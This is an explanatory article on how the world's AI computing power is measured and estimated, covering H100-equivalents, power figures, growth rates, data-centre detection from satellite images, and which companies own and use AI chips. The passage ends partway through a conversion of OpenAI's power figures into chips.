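# AI computing power: who has it, how it is counted, and what limits its growth

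## What AI compute is and how it is measured

AI compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial-intelligence models. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, processors that do one kind of arithmetic very fast. Companies install them in data centres by the tens of thousands. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chip companies had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases such estimates on company accounts, building permits and satellite photographs, because the owners of the chips rarely publish what they have. Estimates use several measures, and mixing them causes much of the confusion about who has how much compute. For example, people may compare gigawatts with calculations per second, or chips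 sold with chips switched on.

### What an AI chip does

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers. To produce the next word of an answer, a computer multiplies those numbers by others that represent the text so far, adds up the products, and repeats this through many layers. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another's results, so an AI chip can do thousands of them at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few at a time.

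Developers use the chips for training and inference. Training sets the model's numbers by running enormous amounts of text or other data through it and adjusting the numbers a little each time. Inference is running the finished model to answer questions, write software or do other work. The leading chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (graphics processing units, named for their origin in computer graphics), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. An H100, a Hopper chip, cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The largest projects need hundreds of thousands of chips.

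### Operations, speed and electricity

The basic unit of calculation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one multiplication or addition of numbers that can have fractional parts. Speed is measured in operations per second, written FLOP/s. The word "compute" can mean either an amount of work or a speed. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into one model, while the compute that a company or a country has is the number of operations its chips could perform each second.

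An H100 can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about two thousand trillion. Multiplying that speed by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives a total of 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations. A thousand H100s running at that speed for a hundred days would do 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, though real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

A chip's speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but the arithmetic faster; as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. AI models still work well with less precise numbers, so developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 or even 4. A speed quoted without its number of bits can therefore be off by a factor of two or more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, at 2.0 × 10²⁰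 FLOP/s in 16-bit operations in March 2025, when it held 200,000 H100-class chips. In 8-bit operations, the same chips come to about 4.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Nvidia also usually lists speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the listed speed. Most AI work does not use it, so Epoch AI halves Nvidia's figure.

The third way to measure compute is by the electrical power it uses. A watt measures how fast a device uses energy, and an AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a running microwave oven. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts. Companies often announce data centres in gigawatts because they have to arrange power with utilities years ahead, but a gigawatt of new chips does more calculation than a gigawatt of old ones.

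OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the clearest example because it has disclosed its year-end power capacity for three consecutive years. It had 0.2 GW in December 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to the equivalent of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100s. Power capacity therefore grew about 9.5-fold in two years while computing power grew about 17-fold, and the computing power per gigawatt rose from roughly 500,000 to roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents. The conversion depends on assumptions about which chips OpenAI was renting, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for the end-2025 figure is 1.25 to 2.19 million H100 equivalents.

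### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips would be simplest, but one chip may be several times as fast as another. Epoch AI therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match it on paper:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts a million of Google's TPU v7 chips as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e), because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts about 1.5 of Amazon's slower Trainium2 chips as one H100e. A company with a million of each would have two million chips and roughly 3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead.

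Chip counts can be misleading even within one product line. Broadcom, which builds TPUs for Google, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled, to 2 million H100e, because the newer models were faster (Epoch AI, *Data Insights*). At the end of 2025, the number of AI chips ever shipped and their total computing power in H100e were both near 20 million, but this was a coincidence that arose because weaker and stronger chips roughly balanced out.

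H100e measures only arithmetic, not memory, which has improved far more slowly. In Nvidia's data-centre chips, the speed of 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth have doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

### Stock, additions and doubling times

The compute stock is all the AI computing power in existence on a given date. Compute additions are the amount added to it in a quarter or a year. The two can grow at different rates. Suppose the world has 10 million H100e and adds 5 million every year. The stock grows by 50% in the first year and 33% in the second, even though additions are flat. A headline about "slowing growth" could refer to either the stock or additions.

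Epoch AI calculates the stock of AI chips by adding up sales since 2022 for Nvidia and since 2023 or 2024 for the other designers. It doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, but this makes little difference because sales have grown so fast that the last two years make up most of the total.

Growth figures come sometimes as a yearly multiple and sometimes as a doubling time. If something grows by a factor *g* each year, then

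doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln *g*

For *g* = 2.5, this gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 0.916, or 9.1 months. An example without logarithms gives about the same result. A quantity that starts at 100 in January and doubles every nine months reaches 200 by October. The next three months are a third of a doubling period, so the quantity grows by a factor of about 1.26, reaching 252 by January, about 2.5 times where it started. Growth of 2.5 times a year is an increase of 150%, not 250%.

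| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute additions, 2023 | about 6× | 4.6 months | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| World compute stock, 2025 | about 3× | 7.6 months | Epoch AI |
| Compute additions since 2024 | about 2.5× | 9.1 months | Epoch AI |
| Chips in the largest AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6× | 17.7 months | Pilz and colleagues |

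Yearly multiples also combine by multiplication. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the largest AI supercomputers grew 1.6 times a year and that the speed of each chip also grew 1.6 times a year, so the speed of the whole machine grew about 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months. That doubling time matches the one for world additions since 2024, but it describes the biggest single machines and does not directly measure how many chips the world buys.

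### From design to the grid

An AI chip begins as a design by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei. Nearly all designers except Huawei rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, which makes the circuits on silicon wafers with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply most of the fast memory, and TSMC joins memory and processor into a single package. Assemblers mount the finished chips in servers with ordinary processors and networking gear, then ship the servers to a data centre that has cooling equipment and backup generators. A substation connects the site to the grid, although some sites start running on their own gas turbines while they wait for that connection. The slowest of these steps limits how fast output can grow.

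Each step takes time, so the number of chips sold differs from the number running. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips. Installation adds a further delay. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, reported in May 2025 that delivered hardware took about three months to start earning money; by late 2025 this had fallen to weeks. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if the lag from sale to use is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two. Delays of this length leave such a large gap only because sales are growing so fast.

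Power figures need a similar question: power for what? The chip is only part of the load. Epoch AI follows the overheads outwards for a data centre full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, and a chip that draws 1,000 watts makes the steps easy to see:

- The server around the chip, with its other processors and connections, multiplies the figure by 1.53, to 1,530 watts.
- Network switches and other computing equipment outside the servers multiply it by 1.14, to about 1,740 watts. This is the chip's share of IT power.
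- Cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by 1.4, to about 2,440 watts. This is its share of facility power.

The last multiplier, which converts IT power to facility power, varies most. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre records assumes 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, and 1.4 for others unless there is better evidence about a particular site. In March 2026, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had an estimated 206 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of IT power, 288 MW of facility power and 254,674 H100e. When a "one-gigawatt" data centre is announced, it is often unclear which kind of power is meant. At Abilene's ratios, a gigawatt of IT power would correspond to 1.24 million H100e, and a gigawatt of facility power to about 880,000.

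### Whose compute?

A company's compute can mean the chips it owns or the chips it uses, including those it rents. A country's compute can also mean the chips located there. These three ways of counting give different answers for the data centre at Sines, on the Portuguese coast. According to Epoch AI's list of large data centres, Nscale, a British cloud company, owns the chips there and Microsoft uses them. The site's roughly 32,000 H100e (as of April 2026) therefore count as British by ownership, American by use and Portuguese by location. All three methods leave out Start Campus, the company that develops the site itself.

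Even a company counted as a user of computing may be a middleman. *AI Chip Owners*, by Epoch AI, notes that Microsoft rents computing from smaller cloud companies and passes some of it on to its own customers. Epoch AI's ownership estimates credit rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so they show very little for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users. Ownership figures overstate what the AI labs inside Google and Meta use, because much of their parent companies' vast computing capacity goes to advertising, recommendations or, in Google's case, outside customers. Adding one company's ownership figure to another's usage figure can easily count the same chips twice.

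### Why people keep count

Compute is the main expense for AI labs. Chips and the computing time to run them made up 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI found a breakdown, and most of their leaders have said publicly that they would buy more compute if they could get it.

Governments have more varied reasons for measuring compute. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and whether the restrictions work depends on how much compute China has and where it comes from. Several governments also impose obligations on developers who train models with more than a set amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues suggest that data on the growth of AI's electricity needs would also help governments plan power grids.

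Forecasters track compute because it has risen steadily alongside progress in AI. The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and Pilz and colleagues call that growth a major driver of what AI systems can now do. The world's chip supply is growing more slowly. The largest developers can make up the difference for a while by using a bigger share of the total stock, but how long they can do this depends on the size of the stock and how much of it they already use.

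## How the world's AI chips are counted

Outsiders have two main ways to estimate how much AI compute the world has. They can estimate the number of chips sold from chip designers' revenue, or they can find data centres and estimate how many chips each one holds. The first method gives a world total but doesn't show where the chips are or whether they are switched on. The second shows both, but only for the sites outsiders have found, which hold roughly half of the world's AI compute.

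### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI estimates the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips make up the large majority of the world's AI compute. Nvidia is the easiest to follow because it reports its revenue every quarter and says roughly which products earned it.

You and colleagues start with Nvidia's data-centre revenue from computing equipment, excluding networking gear. This compute revenue grew from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year ending in January 2025. They count 95% to 99% of it as hardware because a little comes from software and cloud services. They then divide each quarter's revenue among Nvidia's products. Nvidia doesn't publish a full breakdown, but its executives disclose many of the figures when they present results. For example, Blackwell chips brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January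 2025, about a third of data-centre revenue, and made up nearly 70% of compute revenue the next quarter.

The last input is the average price of each chip, which You and colleagues estimate from press reports and analysts' figures. They use $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell chip in a GB200 system. Large buyers get discounts that they rarely disclose. Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers, so part of its compute revenue comes from other components.

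The dataset's entry for the A100, the generation before the H100, shows the whole calculation on a small scale. It covers February and March 2022, when Nvidia sold roughly $1.77 billion worth of A100s:

$1.77 billion ÷ $12,000 per chip ≈ 148,000 chips

148,000 chips × 0.315 ≈ 46,600 H100e

The 0.315 is the A100's peak 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100.

Nvidia reports its revenue exactly, but the price and the product mix can only be guessed within a range. You et al. therefore run a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input from its plausible range, does the division, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the published estimate, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. For these A100s, the interval runs from about 113,000 to 191,000 chips, or 36,000 to 60,000 H100e. In most of the dataset's intervals, the upper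 bound is about twice the lower bound.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has disclosed figures that provide an unusually good check on the method. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. He gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately. For the same shipments, You and colleagues estimate 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Their total of 6.84 million is close to Huang's 7 million, but their Blackwell estimate is about 15% too low. This error affects the total in H100e more than the total number of chips, because Blackwells are much faster than Hoppers. The researchers may have attributed too much revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell.

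The agreement on Hoppers is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed a software bug that had made its prices too high. The corrected model gave more Hoppers than Huang had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which brought the count back to nearly where it had been.

Google doesn't report how many TPUs it buys, so You and colleagues use the revenue of its supplier, Broadcom. In 2025, Broadcom had about $20 billion of revenue from AI chips and networking. Its executives said custom AI chips made up about 65% of this, or $13 billion, and analysts' estimates suggest that Google bought about 90% of those chips. That puts Broadcom's revenue from TPUs at roughly $12 billion.

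To get a price, You and colleagues add up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and circuit board, then add Broadcom's profit. At a gross margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $2,500. They estimate that Google pays about $4,100 for a TPU v6e and about $12,000 for the more powerful v7.

The product mix then matters a great deal, since $12 billion would buy 2.9 million v6e TPUs or 1 million v7 TPUs. In January 2026, after talking to experts, Epoch AI revised its estimates to assume a faster shift between TPU generations at Google and lower margins at Broadcom. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and their total cost by 3%, but raised its estimate of their computing power by 36%.

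AMD's chips also have to be estimated indirectly, because the company reports AI chips and ordinary server processors together. Epoch AI has no useful revenue figure for Amazon, so it starts from data centers instead. Two campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. Amazon reported that revenue from renting out Trainium2 grew 150% in the third quarter of 2025, just after those campuses started up. Growth from 1 to 2.5 means that 60% of that quarter's revenue was new, which suggests that the two campuses held more than half of the chips Amazon was renting out. Allowing for chips that Amazon keeps for its own services, Epoch AI estimates a total of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. It has less confidence in this estimate than in any of the others.

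For Huawei, You and colleagues combine outside analysts' counts, which for 2025 range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They favor the higher figure and convert it to 530,000 H100e. The world added about 13 million H100e that year, so the disagreement hardly affects the world total, but it matters a lot for estimates of China's compute.

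### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI first released the dataset on 8 January 2026 with a total of more than 15 million H100e, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported. By May, Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Most of the difference is probably because the January figures for Nvidia ran only to October 2025, and chip companies sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of the year. The upward revision of the estimate for Google's TPUs would account for some of the rest.

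Stanford University's AI Index gives a figure in between, 17.1 million H100e by early 2026. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* at one point reports this as "17.1 million GPUs", which confuses equivalents with actual chips. The article also describes AI data centres as using 29.6 GW of power in late 2025, of which 11.8 GW went to the chips. The total is 2.5 times the chips' share, about what one would expect given the overheads for servers, networks and cooling. But 29.6 GW is probably what the sites could draw at full load. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centres use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, which would put actual use between 18 and 24 GW.

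Companies had sold a total of about 31 million H100e by mid-2026, according to two calculations. The first starts with the roughly 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the combined peak 8-bit computing power of all chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which brings the total to about 31 million. The second calculation adds up quarterly sales. If sales were 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and grew at 2.5 times a year, or 26% a quarter, the next two quarters added 5.0 and 6.3 million to the 20 million already sold.

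Epoch AI's latest estimate of the growth rate of compute additions since 2024 is 2.5. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for H100s. The data contain some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet booked sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

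Many articles from early 2026 give a faster rate, also from Epoch AI, of 3.3-fold a year, or a doubling every seven months. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, describes it as a trend fitted to the compute sold each quarter since 2022. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1.

A single trend line spreads the surge of 2023 over the whole period. If sales grow sixfold in one year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, they multiply by 37.5 overall, the same as growing about 3.3-fold every year. The old and new estimates are therefore largely consistent about what happened, but the old one is a poor guide to how fast additions are growing now. Adding companies partway through a series can also make growth look faster than it was, and this happened in the older data. *Globalni kapacitet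 AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, an article in the Croatian technology magazine Mreža, notes that figures for Nvidia and Google began in 2022 and those for the other designers only in 2024.

The headlines also used the word "capacity" for a trend in quarterly sales. Growth in the total stock has slowed later than growth in additions, because the stock still consisted almost entirely of chips sold during the boom. The stock roughly tripled in 2025, while additions grew 2.7-fold. Its 2.6-fold growth in the year to mid-2026 suggests that it is now settling towards the same growth rate as additions.

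### Sold, running and retired

Epoch AI estimates how much compute was running at the end of 2025 from chip companies' cumulative sales one or two quarters earlier. Those sales totaled about 12 million H100e by the end of June and 16 million by the end of September, compared with 20 million by the end of December.

If the stock grows by a factor *g* each year and chips take *t* years to enter service, then

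share of sold compute that is running = *g*^(−*t*)

If the stock of chips triples every year and each chip starts running one quarter after it is counted, 3^(−0.25), or 76%, of the counted stock is running at any time. With a lag of two quarters, the share is 58%. If the stock grew by only 20% a year, 96% would be running with a one-quarter lag.

| Date | Sold | Running, one-quarter lag | Running, two-quarter lag |
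|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 million H100e | 16 million | 12 million |
| Middle of 2026 | about 31 million | about 25 million | about 20 million |

Epoch AI has no direct measurement of the lag across the whole industry and uses one quarter as its reference case. Applying the same lag to every company is only an approximation, because the sales data count different companies' chips at different stages. Google's TPUs are counted when Broadcom ships them, while most of the evidence for Amazon's chips comes from data centres that are already running.

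The totals also still include retired and failed chips. Chips typically last three to six years, according to You et al., so some from 2022 may already be out of use. The effect on the totals is limited because most of the stock is recent. Of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 13 million were sold that year. Additions in 2025 were 2.7 times those of 2024, which implies about 5 million for 2024 and less than 2 million for all earlier years. If all of those older chips were out of use, the stock would be about 9% smaller. Early failures among newer chips would reduce it further. Retirements will matter more if growth slows, because older chips will then make up a larger share of the stock.

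### From satellite images to chips

The second method starts with buildings. Epoch AI's researchers learn of new sites from company announcements, local news and social media. They also find some by chance, as when they were looking for one of Meta's data centres in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. When they know only the county, they search satellite images for large cooling units with fans, a row of diesel generators and a substation, which a warehouse lacks. After *The New York Times* reported on Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they looked for freshly cleared land in Madison County and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

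A series of satellite images shows when land clearing began, when the roofs went on and when the cooling units arrived. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show cleared land and roofs, but counting the fans on cooling units takes commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Permits provide some information that images can't. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators. Their combined output often matches the site's peak load, although operators of the largest sites increasingly install much less backup.

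The researchers then turn cooling into power. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, so equipment that can remove 200 MW of heat can serve a little under 200 MW of computing. Using the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how the capacity of a cooling unit depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two formulas do the rest:

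IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × overhead for servers and networking)

Epoch AI calculated that one building of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has 210.5 MW of cooling, based on its seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Some of that cooling removes heat from power supplies and lighting. If their share is 10%, an illustrative figure, the IT equipment would draw about 191 MW. That would be enough for about 110,000 chips if each draws 1,000 watts and servers and networking bring the total per chip to 1.74 times that.

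Epoch AI usually has to infer which chips a site contains from what its owner was buying a quarter earlier. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPU v6e and v7. Its site figures in H100e therefore depend partly on its sales figures, but its sales figures for Amazon also depend partly on its site figures. To avoid circular reasoning, it infers the chips at each site using only ownership data that doesn't depend on the site figures.

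The cooling estimates could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because operators can run the same equipment in different ways, but they have been more accurate in practice. In the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. Where it had some other figure to compare, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its cooling estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the cooling model using those same comparisons, so they somewhat overstate the method's accuracy. For a new site, it expects its estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

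The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size, and so got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. Comparing several sources for the same site makes such errors easier to catch. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates based on cooling, chip numbers and direct reports of power capacity. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW.

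### How much the site count covers

By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 96 sites with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power. It counts buildings as one site if they share a hardware owner or operator and are within roughly 10 kilometres of each other. On 3 December, it estimated that the sites it tracks held 46% of the AI compute running worldwide, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because both the compute at these sites and the world total are estimates. The world total depends on the sales estimates and the deployment lag.

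Much of what's missing is probably in small data centres. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, and data centres below 100 MW get less press attention and are harder to spot, though together they hold a lot of compute. Epoch AI's data also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. Coverage is best in the United States. Many governments elsewhere don't put permits online, and operators in China often enclose their substations in buildings. To get a more balanced picture, Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States. The method also fails on some buildings even after researchers have found them. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

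Even when analysts can estimate a site's power well, they may not know who uses the site, because cloud companies often keep secret which AI lab rents a particular building. Plans are even less certain. Permits are the best evidence of what a company intends to build, but they would not have shown that Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025.

Epoch AI's older list of GPU clusters included more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and provided the data for the supercomputer trends of Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI estimated that these made up only 10% to 20% of the performance of all such clusters. The newer project covers a much larger share with fewer than 100 sites, because it started with the biggest sites and those have become enormous. The 3.3-fold growth rate came from chip sales and so covered most of the world's compute, but a news brief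 by the consultancy Tech Jack Solutions presented it as covering only 10% to 20%.

### What H100e leaves out

Both methods express their results in H100e, which compares chips only by their peak arithmetic speed. This comparison works best for training, where a chip can keep its arithmetic units busy on large batches of data. Inference often depends more on memory. To produce each new piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights and stored results from the text so far, and it does relatively little arithmetic on each number it reads. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed without improving its memory may therefore barely speed up inference.

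AI agents add to the load on memory. An agent works through a long task in many small steps, such as reading a file, running a program and reading the result. The record of what it has done can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), and each step adds a few more. The system caches the processed record so that it doesn't have to reprocess it all at each step, but each agent needs its own share of fast memory.

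Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once. It takes into account memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index assumes that each request comes with 262,000 tokens already in the cache and about 1,000 new ones to process. On that workload, one GB300, Nvidia's upgraded Blackwell, can do as much as eight H200s, although its advantage in peak 8-bit operations is far smaller.

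By this measure, the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while peak operations grew 2.6-fold. The agent capacity of the average H100e in the stock therefore rose by about 77%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the switch to Blackwell chips, which by mid-2026 supplied about 73% of agent capacity but only 50% of peak operations. For the same peak speed, Blackwell chips had about 2.7 times the agent capacity of the rest of the stock.

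Epoch AI expects growth in the total agent capacity of the world's AI chips to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 had 3.3 times the agent capacity of those sold a year earlier, but the total grew faster than that, so its growth rate has to fall. The next hardware upgrade is also smaller. Moving from an H200 to a GB300 raises agent capacity eightfold, while moving from a GB300 to a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform raises it about 2.2-fold.

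These figures are calculated from chip specifications and leave out how well the software uses the hardware. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 system with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the system reached only about half the predicted throughput. If every chip falls short by the same proportion, the growth figure doesn't change. Growth would be lower if only Blackwell chips fell short. Halving their contribution would cut the mid-2026 total to 63.5% of the estimate. Growth since mid-2025 would then be about 2.9-fold if the mid-2025 total were left unchanged, and higher if the Blackwells in that total were halved too. Agent capacity would therefore still have grown faster than peak operations, but by much less than in the original estimate.

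Other groups measure inference directly. SemiAnalysis runs recorded coding-agent traffic on more than 1,000 chips of many types. Much like Li, it describes real use as involving long contexts and heavy reuse of earlier text. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and hardware, replays coding agents' work to measure how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt while keeping each acceptably fast. NVIDIA reports that on this test, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GB300 systems serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s.

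That is well above Li's eightfold gain per chip. The difference is larger than it seems because a GB300 draws more power than an H200, so Li's gain per megawatt is less than eightfold. Nvidia reported its own best case, with requests averaging about 27,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of the length Li assumes. A new chip's advantage over an old one varies this much with the model, software and task length, so no single conversion rate can replace H100e for every kind of work.

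## Which companies own the chips and which AI labs use them

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other AI lab at the time but owned almost none, so estimating how much compute each lab can use requires different evidence from estimating how much each company owns.

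### The owners

Google owns the most AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts its holdings at around 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that comes from its own TPUs, and the rest is mostly Nvidia hardware. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together owned about 36% of the total. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, or 10%, with about four-fifths in Nvidia chips and the rest in AMD chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. The remaining quarter or so belonged to smaller cloud companies, SpaceX and many other buyers, for which Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

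Custom chips are easy to assign to owners, since nearly every TPU has so far gone to Google and every Trainium chip to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them. It does disclose the share of its data-centre revenue that comes from large cloud companies, which was about half for most of 2025. Epoch AI counts Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle as this group and divides the revenue among them using analysts' estimates. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-centre products brought in about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and these companies buy little else from Nvidia, so Microsoft's share of data-centre revenue was 19% ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21%.

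Epoch AI used capital spending as a check. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, even though AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It chose about 9% each for Amazon and Google and 7% to 8% for Oracle, so that the shares would add up to roughly what Nvidia had disclosed. It then assigned each company its share of the Nvidia chips sold outside China, with a small adjustment because the biggest buyers pay less per chip.

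The hyperscalers' combined share is more certain than the split between companies, since Nvidia's disclosures would look the same if Google had bought fewer Nvidia chips than estimated and Oracle more. The overlap between the ranges for individual companies overstates the uncertainty about their ranking, because an error in Nvidia's total sales would move all the ranges in the same direction.

The method leaves out the custom chips that Meta and Microsoft make in small numbers, and any chips smuggled into China. It also attributes a data centre to one technology company even when outside investors own part of it through a joint venture, as they do at some of SpaceX's sites.

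### What the labs use

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five American labs had available for research, training and inference. "Use" here includes chips that a lab has rented but left idle.

| Lab, end of 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | A share of Google's chips |
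| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | A share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | Chips at its own data centres |

OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. SpaceXAI was probably fifth. Its range is the narrowest because SpaceX, which now owns the lab, has published the chip counts for its two Colossus data centres. Epoch AI's median for SpaceXAI was slightly lower, at 615,000 H100e, when it launched the dataset in September 2026.

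### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published a series of year-end power figures (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 GW). The 2025 figure was still a projection when OpenAI released it, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* reported. To convert power into a number of chips, Epoch AI calculates the power per chip by dividing a typical server's power by the number of chips in it and adding the usual 14% for equipment outside the server.

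| Chip | Server power per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | IT power per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 812.5 W | 926 W | 0.315 | 2,940 W |
| H100 or H200 | 1,275 W | 1,454 W | 1 | 1,454 W |
| GB200 | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 826 W |
| GB300 | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 876 W |

The answer then depends on which chips OpenAI rents, which it hasn't disclosed. It rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that old chips stay in the fleet and that each year's new capacity has the same mix as Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier. The full model draws the mix from sales data, but a few round numbers come very close to its results:

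- **End of 2023, 200 MW.** If half the power went to A100s and half to H100s, OpenAI had 108,000 A100s, worth 34,000 H100e, and 69,000 H100s. The total is 103,000 H100e, the same as the full model's.
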